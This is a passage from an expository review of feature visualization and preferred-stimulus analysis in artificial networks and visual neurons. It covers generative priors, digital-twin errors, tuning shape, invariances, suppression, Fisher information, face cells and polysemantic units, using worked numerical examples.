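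The theory applies equally to the natural images that activate a unit most strongly, since two functions can share their five highest peaks and differ everywhere else. Photographs pass the path test by definition, but this doesn't make the top few a reliable guide to how the unit responds to the rest.

If simple functions are easier to predict from their maximum, people should understand units better when the units are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which they had scores of how well people understood them. They started searches from photographs and measured how sharply the direction of ascent turned from step to step. Units with smaller turns at the beginning of the search had better scores (a rank correlation of −0.36), but a second measure of linearity, based on the whole search, showed no relationship. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

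Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy hardly changes. Visualizations are therefore a poor basis for an outside audit.

### Content supplied by the prior

A stronger prior keeps the search away from inputs that the system never meets, but it also has more influence on the picture. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this trade-off in mathematical form. Instead of one best image, they look for a collection of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a required average response. The solution is

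q(x) ∝ p(x)e^(βr(x)),

where p(x) is how common an image is in nature, q(x) is how common it is in the new collection, and β sets how much the unit's response counts.

For example, suppose there are only three kinds of image. Grass makes up 90% of natural images and doesn't activate the unit. Fur makes up 10% and evokes a response of 2. A noise pattern evokes a response of 10 but occurs only once in a billion images. The collection then changes with β as follows.

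| β | Grass | Fur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | almost none |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | almost none |
| 2 | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| 3 | almost none | 0.4% | 99.6% |

With a low β, the collection contains mostly what is common in nature, regardless of what the unit responds to, while a high β fills it mostly with the image from outside normal experience. In this invented case a β near 2 works well, but only someone who already knows how the unit responds to photographs could be sure of that.

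Zhou and colleagues draw their images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and use the unit's activation to steer it. This avoids a limitation of text prompts, which can steer a generator only by what the words convey. But the diffusion model supplies p(x), which it learned only from its training images, so a feature in the final picture could still come from the generator.

For example, let x₁ be how much of a curved brown surface an image contains, and x₂ how much of a beak. Suppose a unit responds only to the surface, so its response is r = x₁. A generator trained on photographs of whole animals may have learned to produce the two together, so that a code z between 0 and 1 gives an image with x₁ = z and x₂ = 0.9z. To maximize r, the search raises z to 1, and the image then contains most of a beak, although the beak added nothing to the response. This may be why only one of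 Wang and Ponce's two generators produced a bird-like creature for the same site in a monkey's brain.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the search as a series of steps, each with three terms. The first moves the image towards one that activates the target unit more strongly, the second makes the image more realistic, and the third adds a little random noise. If the unit's activation did not depend on the image at all, the first term would be zero, but the other two would still produce a realistic picture, and a viewer could probably name something in it.

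They admit that when a prior is powerful, it is unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior, the network or both. In defence of their own generator, they report that it can also draw quite unrealistic images. When they trained a network on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, the generator produced images with the wrong colours, as it should. This is good evidence about colour but weaker evidence about objects, because a generator might easily recolour a bird and still be unable to draw the curve of its back alone.

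Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate what a trained generator contributes to an image from what the network contributes. They left such methods out of their comparisons because images from a trained prior are bound to score well for realism. For the same reason, realistic features in an image aren't evidence that the unit needs those features to respond. Their own method, MACO, also relies on a prior, but a weak one that contains no information about specific features such as beaks.

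The problem matters most when a picture suggests something striking. Nguyen and colleagues write that images evolved to activate a macaque's neurons resembled monkeys and the nurses the animal often met. The cells may well have learned to respond to familiar individuals, but the resemblance could also come from the generator, which was trained on ImageNet photographs that include monkeys and people, or from the human viewers who judged it. Comparing the cells' responses to photographs of the nurses and of strangers in the same clothes would be a better test.

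An experimenter can also test a suspicious feature by editing it out and measuring the response again. In the example, removing the beak changes the image from (1, 0.9) to (1, 0) and leaves the response at 1. Another test is to repeat the search with a different generator. Content that appears with only one generator probably isn't necessary for the response, while content that appears with both may be necessary, though two generators trained on the same photographs could add the same unnecessary content.

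### Errors inherited from a digital twin

A search on a digital twin maximizes a prediction, which can be excellent on photographs but badly wrong at the optimum. Suppose that a neuron's response is r = x₁, and that x₂ never exceeds 0.2 in photographs. A twin might have learned

r̂ = x₁ + 5 max(0, x₂ − 0.2).

On every photograph, the second term is zero and the twin is exactly right, so no test on photographs could reveal its error. Among all images of length at most 1, however, the twin's best input is about (0.20, 0.98). The twin predicts a response of 4.1 to this image, but the neuron's response is only 0.2. The neuron's preferred stimulus is (1, 0), with a response of 1.

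A twin can also be wrong about photographs. Researchers usually judge it by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses across all the test images. If a neuron responds strongly to one photograph in a thousand, a set of 10,000 contains about ten examples of responses near its peak. The twin could misjudge several of them and still predict the thousands of ordinary responses well. Before synthesizing anything, experimenters can check whether the test photographs that the twin ranks highest evoked strong responses.

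The synthesized images can be checked in three further ways. The easiest is to train a second twin on the same recordings from a different random start and measure its response to the first twin's images. If an image depends on an accident of the first twin's training, the second twin will probably predict a weaker response. But both twins have the same design and were trained on responses to the same photographs, so they may make the same errors on images unlike those photographs.

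A twin with a different architecture provides a stricter test. Some twins, for instance, borrow their shared layers from a network trained to classify photographs, so their optima may reflect that network's preferences as much as the neuron's. A twin trained only on the recordings wouldn't inherit those preferences. If the two agree, the image probably doesn't depend on the details of one model, but their agreement can't make up for what is missing from the recordings. In the example, neither twin would have any data on images with x₂ above 0.2.

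Only recordings from the animal can show whether the real neuron responds to a synthesized image, which is why Walker and colleagues showed their images to the mice. Such a test needs control images of similar contrast and size, and it should also include images synthesized for other neurons, since an image that excites every cell in the area reveals little about any one of them. If the neuron doesn't respond, the digital twin was wrong about that image, provided that the experimenter has found the same cell again and its responses haven't changed since the first session.

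If the neuron responds strongly, the digital twin made a useful prediction, but a better image could still exist among those whose responses the twin underestimates. The test also can't show which parts of the image mattered. It confirms only that the image works as a whole, and if a prior helped to shape the image, it may include parts that the neuron ignores.

### Images as sources of hypotheses

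Defenders of feature visualization can accept most of this. They reply that the images are meant to suggest what a unit does, and that an unreliable suggestion can still be valuable if someone tests it. *Feature Visualization* already warned that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself.

The best support for this reply comes from cases in which a synthesized image led to a discovery about ordinary inputs. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested that the network associated branches with birds. To test this, they gave it a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network described the photograph correctly, but its caption still included a bird when they edited the bird out.

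They found something similar in a network that recognizes activities in videos. The videos they synthesized for it looked like unrelated frames from an activity such as a basketball game, suggesting that the order of the frames didn't matter. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top answers stayed much the same. In both cases, the synthesized input was unlike the inputs the network would receive in use, but it pointed to a real weakness. Ranking natural photographs might not have revealed the captioning error, because most of the highest-ranked ones would probably have contained birds.

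Geirhos and colleagues largely agree with the defenders. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm an account of it, and always together with other methods, including natural exemplars. They also want anyone who proposes a new method to run the path test. However, people can easily start to treat a suggestive image as evidence. For example, a researcher might synthesize a picture, see a dog's head in it and label the unit a dog-head detector, and later readers might treat the picture as proof of the label.

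To prevent this, the researcher has to state a hypothesis that other inputs could disprove. "This unit responds to dogs' heads" implies that the unit should respond to photographs of dogs' heads that weren't used in the search, and less strongly when the head is covered. It also implies that similar fur on another animal shouldn't be enough to produce the response. The captioning case met this standard because the test used photographs and the hypothesis could easily have been wrong.

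Researchers also need to report how they made and chose the images. A reader can't judge whether a beak came from the generator without knowing which generator was used, or whether an image is typical without seeing the results from other starting points. Geirhos and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose even the number of optimization steps. For one of their figures, they used the settings that looked best, which ranged from 6 steps to 512.

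## What does the preferred stimulus leave out?

Even if a search finds a unit's true preferred stimulus, and no part of the picture comes from a generator or a faulty digital twin, the picture shows only one point of the unit's tuning. Geirhos and colleagues proved that very different tuning functions can share the same extremes, and research on visual neurons shows how real ones differ. Two neurons with the same preferred stimulus may differ in how wide a range of other stimuli they respond to, which changes to the image they tolerate, and what suppresses them. A neuron's response may also identify other stimuli more precisely than the preferred one.

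### Width and shape

Take a V1 neuron that responds to lines, with a mean firing rate of

f(s) = 50 exp(−(s − s₀)² / (2·20²))

spikes (pulses) per second, where s is the angle of the line in degrees and s₀ is the preferred angle. The neuron fires 50 spikes per second at the preferred angle, 44 when the line is 10° away from it and 16 at 30°. Now replace the 20 with a 5. The preferred stimulus and the maximum stay the same, but this second neuron fires fewer than 7 spikes per second at 10° and practically none at 30°. A line at a random angle has about one chance in four of driving the first neuron above half its maximum, and about one in fifteen of doing so for the second.

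Real tuning curves often don't fall to zero. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) uses average figures from earlier recordings in V1. The width, defined the same way as the 20 and the 5 above, was 22.2°, and the least effective angles still produced 16% of the peak response.

Photographs don't differ along a single scale such as angle, so researchers often describe the shape of a neuron's tuning by the distribution of its responses. One measure is *skewness*, which is high when a few responses are far above the rest. Two units with the same maximum response can differ in skewness. A unit whose response is 0 for nine images and 10 for a tenth has a skewness of about 2.7, while a unit whose responses to the ten images are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 has a skewness of 0.

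Karantzas, Franke and colleagues measured skewness in macaques in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026). They recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while the monkeys looked at thousands of images, about seven a second. They trained digital twins on the recordings and kept the neurons whose predicted responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the recorded averages. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98%) but only 205 in V4 (52%). The twins then predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, which would take about two days to show a monkey without a break.

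The neurons ranged continuously from very sparse, responding strongly to only a few photographs, to not sparse at all. For convenience, the team separated sparse from non-sparse neurons at a skewness of 2. Their later analyses cover 315 non-sparse neurons in V1 and 168 in V4, or 71% and 82% of the neurons with good twins. The predicted skewness correlated with the skewness of the recorded responses to the test images at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. The twins therefore captured the shape of the distribution only roughly, although the test images, 75 in V1 and 150 in V4, were also too few to measure it precisely.

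The preferred stimulus may be a fair summary of a very sparse neuron, because little else changes its response. For a non-sparse neuron, most photographs raise or lower the response somewhat, and the preferred stimulus gives little indication of which raise it and which lower it. This may also explain why people in the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues did much worse when the photographs came from just below the top of a network unit's range.

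### Invariances

The complex cell in the standard model of V1 squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. Let one filter match a pattern of stripes, and let the other match the same stripes moved sideways by a quarter of a cycle. If x₁ and x₂ measure how well an image matches each filter, the response is

r = x₁² + x₂².

Among images of length at most 1, the largest response is 1. Every image on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 produces it, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Moving round the circle slides the stripes sideways. Halfway round from (1, 0), at (−1, 0), the light and dark stripes have changed places. The cell therefore has a circle of preferred stimuli, all with stripes of the same angle and width.

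Each run of gradient ascent finds only one of the complex cell's preferred stimuli. The gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), which points away from the blank image at (0, 0). A search that starts from the faint noise (0.03, 0.04) ends at (0.6, 0.8), while one that starts from (0.04, −0.03) ends at (0.8, −0.6). The starting noise therefore determines the position of the stripes. A simple cell with the response r = max(0, x₁) has (1, 0) as its only preferred stimulus, so an experimenter who finds that image for a complex cell can't tell which kind of cell it is. Showing (−1, 0) would distinguish them, because the complex cell responds with 1 and the simple cell with 0.

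Averaging the results of several searches doesn't help. The average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is a blank image, which produces no response. The image halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which produces a response of 0.5. A circle like this is one possible reason Xiao and Kreiman's blended images produced weaker responses.

A search with a diversity term, which rewards images for differing from one another, can reveal invariances. For the complex cell, two images can move to opposite sides of the circle without losing any response. For a linear unit with r = x₁, two images at right angles, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each produce only 0.71 of the maximum response. A smaller loss of response for a given amount of variety is a rough sign that the unit is more invariant.

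Cadena and colleagues applied such a search to artificial networks in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018). Even in the early layers of VGG-19, some units responded almost identically wherever the stripes were positioned, much like a complex cell. Others kept responding when the pattern had small local distortions. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50 behaved differently, so two networks that do the same task can have units with different invariances.

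In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), Ding and colleagues applied the idea to digital twins of mouse V1 neurons, then showed the resulting images to the mice and confirmed that they drove the neurons strongly. They found receptive fields with two parts, one where a texture could slide without weakening the response and one where the pattern had to stay in place. In photographs that excited these neurons, the border between the parts tended to line up with the boundary of an object. Ding and colleagues suggest that the neurons may help to separate objects from backgrounds with a different texture. A single optimal image couldn't have led them to this hypothesis, because the texture and the fixed pattern look equally necessary in it.

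The images that such a search finds depend on how the program measures difference. If it compares pixels, sliding the stripes by half a cycle counts as a very large change, although a person would hardly notice it. Finding several different images that excite a unit doesn't prove that the unit has an invariance, since it may respond to several unrelated things. The experimenter can check by gradually changing one image into another. On the circle, the response stays at 1 all the way, as long as the images in between are shifted stripes and not blends.

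Invariances also exist below the maximum, even in a linear unit with a single preferred stimulus. The unit r = 3x₁ + 4x₂ gives 5 to both (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2). Similarly, Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, constructed faces that looked drastically different but evoked identical responses in a single monkey face cell. They took this as evidence against the old assumption that face cells encode particular people. In their account, as Karantzas and colleagues summarize it, about 50 dimensions describe a face, and each cell responds to a weighted sum of them. A face can then change in about 49 independent directions without affecting the cell. A picture of the face that excites the cell most doesn't show any of these directions.

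### Features that suppress a neuron

Many neurons fire steadily even when there is nothing to see, so a stimulus can lower their firing as well as raise it. For a linear unit this adds nothing new. If r = 10 + 3x₁ + 4x₂, the best image of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8) and the worst is (−0.6, −0.8), its photographic negative. A nonlinear unit is different. Consider

r = 10 + 8 max(0, x₁) − 6 max(0, x₂).

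The best image is (1, 0), with a response of 18, and the worst is (0, 1), with a response of 4. The best image does not contain the second feature at all. Someone who knew only this image and the baseline of 10 would probably expect (0, 1) to have no effect. They would also be surprised by (0.6, 0.8), which contains a lot of the preferred feature but evokes the same response as a blank screen.

Karantzas and colleagues looked for such features in the non-sparse neurons. They ranked the 1.2 million photographs by predicted response and examined both ends of the ranking. They also used the digital twins to synthesize images, with gradient ascent for the strongest response and gradient descent for the weakest. Every image had the same vector length within the neuron's receptive field.

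The images that produced the strongest responses in V1 showed edges and stripes, as expected, and those that produced the weakest also showed definite patterns. Physiologists already knew that stripes at right angles to the preferred ones can suppress a V1 cell, but these suppressing patterns also differed from the preferred ones in stripe width, position or texture. In V4, the images with the strongest responses contained curved contours, textured surfaces and particular combinations of colours, and those with the weakest contained other contours, textures and colours that looked just as specific.

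The team used DreamSim, the network trained to match people's judgements of similarity, to test whether a neuron's weakest images shared anything beyond lacking its preferred feature. These images resembled one another significantly more than random images did for all 168 V4 neurons and for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons. The strongest images gave a similar result, passing the same test for 293 of the V1 neurons. Simulated cells behaved differently from the real neurons. An ideal simple cell responded least to shifted versions of its preferred stripes, and an ideal complex cell responded weakly to a variety of images with nothing obvious in common.

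The team also tested whether a neuron's strongest and weakest images help predict its responses to other images. They used about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes, each showing a textured object against a textured background. For every V4 neuron, they measured how similar each scene was to the scene with the highest predicted response and to the one with the lowest. A linear combination of these two similarities explained on average 23% of the variance in the responses of non-sparse neurons, compared with 13% for sparse neurons. When they replaced both extremes with random scenes, these figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the weakest scene made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed them for sparse ones.

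These percentages describe how well the similarities predict the digital twin's responses, not the neuron's. The findings differ in whether their evidence comes from the twin or from the neuron itself.

| Finding | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Neurons with a higher baseline tend to be less sparse | Recorded baselines; predicted sparseness |
| The twin can pick out a non-sparse neuron's strongest and weakest images from a small test set | Recorded responses |
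| Particular features suppress non-sparse neurons | Predicted responses to photographs and synthesized images; checked on a second model |
| Similarity to the strongest and weakest scenes explains 23% or 13% of the variance | Predicted responses |
| Images that suppress one neuron often excite others in the same area | Predicted responses |

For each neuron, the team took the test image with the lowest predicted response and checked the recorded response to it. For non-sparse neurons, that response was generally among the lowest and below the baseline. For sparse neurons, it could rank anywhere, which makes sense because nearly all images leave such neurons close to their baseline. This is good evidence that some photographs suppress non-sparse neurons and that the twins can identify those photographs. But the test used only 75 photographs, so it doesn't establish which of 1.2 million would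 produce the weakest response, and the monkeys never saw the synthesized images.

The second model for V1 differed from the first only in its random start. The test for V4 was stricter because the second model had a different architecture and learned only from the recordings. In both areas, the second model also predicted very high responses to the strongest images and very low ones to the weakest. The images still need to be shown to the animals, and Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has done this with suppressing images.

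In an assessment published with the article and its reviews, the editors of *eLife* called the work a "fundamental advance" and the evidence that many neurons have two opposed preferences "compelling". One of the two reviewers was more critical. This reviewer thought that losing half the V4 neurons might cast doubt on the V4 results, pointed out that researchers already knew suppression can be selective, and wasn't sure that the new term "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. The researchers changed the text but added no new analyses, and the reviewer accepted the revision. The researchers also withdrew their claim that equal vector length rules out an effect of contrast, since a nonlinear cell may respond differently to two patterns of the same length.

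The assessment seems fair about selective suppression in general but generous about the particular features, since nearly all the evidence for them comes from model predictions. Other recordings support the general finding. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) report that the responses of neurons in the primate visual cortex to natural images often have two tails, one unusually strong and one unusually weak. Karantzas and colleagues note that these recordings came from V4, and that the preferred and "anti-preferred" images there also seemed unrelated. For about a thousand neurons in their own recordings from three visual areas of mice, the twins predicted much the same pattern as in monkeys. Researchers have begun to use both ends of the range. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes V1 and V4 neurons in words, starting from both the most and the least activating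 images.

None of this shows how the suppression arises. A neighbouring inhibitory cell could be responding to the suppressing feature, or the neuron could be receiving less excitation than usual. How a neuron's two features relate is also unclear. The team saw no consistent opposition between them, such as vertical against horizontal, but hasn't yet measured the features separately.

### Suppression in artificial networks

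Many networks that classify images use a rule called ReLU. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, and its activation is max(0, z). Inputs with z = −50 and z = −0.1 both give an activation of 0, so a very large number of images tie for the lowest activation. In this respect the unit resembles a sparse neuron with no baseline firing.

Suppression still affects such a unit. Let x₁ be the amount of fur in an image and x₂ the amount of water, both between 0 and 1, and let z = x₁ − 2x₂. The preferred stimulus is (1, 0), a picture of fur. An image with as much fur and some water, (1, 0.6), has z = −0.2 and doesn't activate the unit. The synthesized image can't show this, because a picture of fur without water looks the same whether water suppresses the unit or has no effect on it. A researcher with access to the network can detect the suppression by running the search on z instead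 of the activation, looking for the image that makes z lowest.

Other networks contain units whose activation can be negative, and the next layer uses these values too. If a unit's activation ranges from −8 to 5 and a unit in the next layer gives it a weight of 2, its contribution ranges from −16 to 10. Activation maximization finds only the input that produces the 10, although the input that produces the −16 has a larger effect in magnitude.

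When such a unit outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs, even which extreme counts as preferred is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two reversals cancel, but the input that produced the unit's largest activation now produces its smallest. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have opposite preferred stimuli for the same unit. Neurons don't have this symmetry, because a firing rate can't be negative and so its sign can't be reversed.

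Some evidence suggests that the low end of a unit's range is informative in practice. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a unit's responses better when they had also seen images that activated it weakly. Karantzas and colleagues cite research on DINO, a network that learns from unlabelled images, which found that some directions across many units have opposite meanings at their two ends. They also cite modelling work in which letting units respond negatively changed the circuits that a network developed. But results about directions across many units don't show how often a single unit's negative responses correspond to a separate feature. The question of what a low value means also arises for weak feature activations in language models.

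### Which stimuli does the response distinguish best?

A common way to summarize a V1 neuron is by its preferred angle, as if the neuron's job were to report lines at that angle. But a response is useful to the rest of the brain only to the extent that it helps to tell one stimulus from another. The *Fisher information* measures how well a response distinguishes a stimulus from very similar ones. If p(n|s) is the probability of counting n spikes when the stimulus is s, it is

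J(s) = E[(d/ds log p(n|s))²],

where E is the average over the counts that s produces. J is large when a small change in the stimulus makes the observed count much more or much less probable. It also limits how precisely anyone can work out s from the count. Any method that is right on average has a typical error (standard deviation) of at least 1/√J.

Suppose that the number of spikes varies according to a *Poisson* distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Over a time window T, the mean count is μ = T f(s), and the slope of log p(n|s) is (μ′/μ)(n − μ), where μ′ is the slope of μ. The average of (n − μ)² is the variance, μ. Squaring the slope and averaging therefore gives (μ′)²/μ, or

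J(s) = T f′(s)² / f(s).

For the first neuron, with a width of 20° and a half-second window, this formula gives the following values.

| Distance from the preferred angle | Mean number of spikes | Fisher information (per square degree) | Smallest typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 | 0 | no limit can be given |
| 10° | 22.1 | 0.014 | 8.5° |
| 20° | 15.2 | 0.038 | 5.1° |
| 28.3° | 9.2 | 0.046 | 4.7° |
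| 40° | 3.4 | 0.034 | 5.4° |
| 60° | 0.3 | 0.006 | 12.7° |

The information is zero at the preferred angle because the tuning curve is flat there. Turning the line 5° from the peak changes the mean spike count from 25 to 24.2, while the count typically varies by about 5 between presentations. Turning it from 26° to 31° changes the mean from 10.7 to 7.5, while the count varies by only about 3. The neuron fires less than half as much on this flank, but small differences in angle are easier to detect from its response.

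Fisher information measures only how well a neuron's response distinguishes a stimulus from its close neighbours. A line 28° to the left of the preferred angle produces the same mean count as a line 28° to the right, so the error of 4.7° applies only if something else, such as another neuron, settles which side the line is on. Fisher information also doesn't reflect that the preferred stimulus evokes a response that distant stimuli practically never evoke.

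Butts and Goldman therefore used a measure that takes all the stimuli into account. They calculated how much each response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, measured in bits. If four angles are equally likely, the uncertainty before the response is 2 bits. A response that only one angle can evoke removes both bits, a response that two angles evoke equally often removes one, and a response that all four evoke equally often removes none. The *stimulus-specific information* of an angle is the average number of bits removed by the responses to that angle. For example, an angle scores 1 bit if half of its responses are ones that only it can evoke and the other half are ones that all four angles evoke equally often.

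They calculated this for a model neuron with a width of 30°. With little noise, the best-encoded angles were 37° to either side of the preferred one, near the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded angle was the preferred one. Strong noise blurs the small differences in firing rate on the flanks, so many angles could have produced a moderate rate. A very high rate is less ambiguous because only angles near the preferred one are likely to produce it.

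The V1 neurons with average properties were already in the noisy regime. They fired a mean of 39 spikes at the peak and encoded the preferred stimulus best. For a neuron that fired three times as much, and so had less noise relative to its response, the best-encoded angles were on the flanks, although the peak was almost as good. The neuron in the table fires only 25 spikes at its peak, so by this measure its preferred angle may well be its best-encoded one, even though its Fisher information there is zero.

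The stimuli a neuron tells us most about also depend on the other neurons in the group. A cricket has four neurons that respond to wind direction, with preferred directions 90° apart. At the noise level measured in the animal, each neuron on its own was most informative about winds 67° from its preferred direction. With three times as much noise, it was most informative about winds from its preferred direction. Butts and Goldman then calculated how much one neuron added to the information from the other three. The noise had to be five times the measured level before the neuron added most at its preferred direction, because the group averages out some of the noise. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* (Yarrow and Seriès, 2015) likewise describes a neuron's preferred stimulus as the best encoded in small populations with high variability.

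Which stimuli are most informative also depends on the task. When the task was to distinguish two angles 6° apart, the model neuron was most informative on its flanks at every noise level. When the task was to distinguish opposite directions, it was most informative if one of them was its preferred direction. A physiologist who studies how animals detect an object may therefore be right to concentrate on the preferred stimulus, while one who studies how they tell similar objects apart should probably look at the flanks. The preferred stimulus alone can't show where the flanks are or how noisy the responses are.

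### Face cells and other objects

Research on face cells is an extreme case of focusing on the preferred stimulus. Because faces excite these cells most, researchers have studied them almost exclusively with faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, showed monkeys hundreds of other objects and recorded from neurons in and around the face patches, the regions where face cells cluster. The neurons responded to some objects more than to others, and the pattern of these weaker responses predicted how strongly a neuron preferred faces. It also provided information about the neuron's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

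Colour and simple shape properties couldn't account for the connection. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, the same group later studied objects that happen to look like faces. They fitted a model to the cells' responses using only images without real or illusory faces, and it could account for the cells' responses to illusory faces. They suggest that features such as dark holes or round shapes are more common in illusory-face images but also occur in ordinary objects. Someone who saw only a cell's preferred face could easily miss that such parts excite the cell on their own.

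More recent recordings show a limit to what we can learn from the weaker responses. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each image with 60 numbers from AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. For each cell, they estimated the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its response increased, once from the objects and once from the faces. If a face cell had one fixed tuning function of this kind, the two directions should have agreed. Averaged over the whole response, they were essentially unrelated, and the direction from objects explained none of the variation in responses to faces.

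The team found the reason by dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the two directions were similar, and both pointed towards faces. Then the direction for faces changed abruptly, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In one face patch, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions, and the cells became sensitive to finer details that help distinguish one face from another. The object responses that Vinken and colleagues studied are therefore probably a good guide to how a face cell detects a face, but not to how it later distinguishes between faces.

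A face cell's preferred face therefore also depends on when the experimenter counts the spikes. Suppose face A evokes 60 spikes per second early in the response and 20 later, while face B evokes 40 and then 50. Face A is the preferred stimulus in the early window, and face B is in the later one. If the two windows are equally long, B has the higher average across both, at 45 spikes per second to A's 40. An evolutionary search that scores images by the average firing rate they evoke between 50 and 200 milliseconds, as Wang and Ponce's did, would blend the two stages on such a cell.

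Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, goes further in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*. She thinks neuroscientists should abandon strict definitions of tuning in which a cell has a fixed response to each stimulus. The recordings support her for faces, but the same cells kept stable tuning for other objects. A fixed function may therefore still describe many neurons reasonably well, as long as the experimenter has checked that their tuning doesn't change during the response.

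## What if a unit responds to several unrelated things?

A short phrase such as "dog's head" can describe a unit only if the inputs that strongly activate it have something in common. Some units, called *polysemantic*, respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

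Neuroscientists use the related term *mixed selectivity* when a neuron's response depends on a combination of task variables, such as which object an animal saw and what it has to do next. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activity across units. "Polysemantic" describes how one unit responds, and superposition is one possible cause. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes the common practice of treating the two as the same.

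A unit can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several different cases *multifaceted*, and reserve "polysemantic" for units whose cases are unrelated. For example, GoogLeNet has units that respond to dogs' heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers process the two orientations along separate, mirrored paths that inhibit each other, and a later unit combines them, much like the "or" in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme.

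Olah and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to cats and cars as unrelated things, rather than to a subtle feature they share, because the synthesized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They judge this by eye. Cat faces and car fronts do both have a pair of shiny round things side by side, but the legs support their conclusion because they look nothing like headlights. Covering the whiskers or the headlights in photographs and measuring the response again would be a more convincing test.

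Polysemantic units also make it harder to trace how a network computes anything. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the connection could matter for any of 25 pairs of meanings, and its single weight doesn't show which.

### What each kind of image hides

Let c be the amount of cat in an image and v the amount of car, and let a unit's response be

r = 0.9c + 0.8v.

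If the search allows any image with c² + v² ≤ 1, the preferred stimulus is about (0.75, 0.66), with a response of 1.20. A pure cat, (1, 0), produces 0.9, and a pure car, (0, 1), produces 0.8. The synthesized image is therefore a blend of cat and car that may not appear in any photograph.

The blend doesn't show whether the unit responds to either thing or only to both together. A second unit, with the response r = min(1.6c, 1.8v), doesn't respond at all to a pure cat or a pure car. But its preferred stimulus is also about (0.75, 0.66) and its maximum response is also 1.20, so a viewer who sees only the two synthesized images can't tell the units apart.

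Ranking photographs fails in a different way. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photographs of cats, with c spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1,000 photographs of cars, with v spread the same way. No photograph shows both. The best car gives the first unit a response of 0.8. Every cat with c above 0.89 produces a higher response, so the top 111 or so photographs all show cats. Someone who looks at the top nine, or even the top hundred, will label the unit a cat detector, although the best car produces 89% of the highest response to any cat.

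The best image for a polysemantic unit isn't always a blend. If the response is r = max(0.9c, 0.8v), the blend evokes only 0.67, while the best image, a pure cat, evokes 0.9. The other feature has its own separate peak, as with the two-pixel "or", so repeated searches from different starting images could find both.

### A separate search for each kind of image

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made such searches systematic. They first sorted the photographs that activate a unit into groups, then started one search from each group.

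1. The program runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and records the 4,096 activations that each one causes in a late layer.
2. It compresses these numbers into a two-dimensional map, on which photographs with similar activations lie close together.
3. It divides the map into ten clusters.
4. It averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts activation maximization from that average image.

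For the "grocery store" unit, the searches produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. A single search might have mixed these or shown only one. A unit inside the network has no class of its own, so the program uses the 1,000 photographs (or patches of photographs), out of 50,000, that activate it most. In the example with cats and cars, the top 1,000 would contain about 529 cats and 471 cars if nothing else activated the unit, so clustering should separate them easily.

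The images for a single unit showed no noticeable variety in the first two layers but became more diverse in later ones. One unit in the sixth layer seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, which suggested the label "something underwater". Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unit really mixes different things or their clusters had failed to separate them. They tried two methods for tracing which parts of an image had activated the unit, but neither settled the question.

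They also started searches from blends of two photographs from different clusters, such as a close-up of an ostrich's head and a distant view of ostriches on a plain. The resulting images usually showed one type or the other rather than a hybrid. This fits the unit that takes a maximum better than the one that adds, although the constraints that keep the images natural may also have made hybrids less likely.

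The method has limits. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and the starting image doesn't always determine where the search ends. For one unit, searches from an average photocopier image and an average truck image both produced a yellow dog.

### Three features in two dimensions

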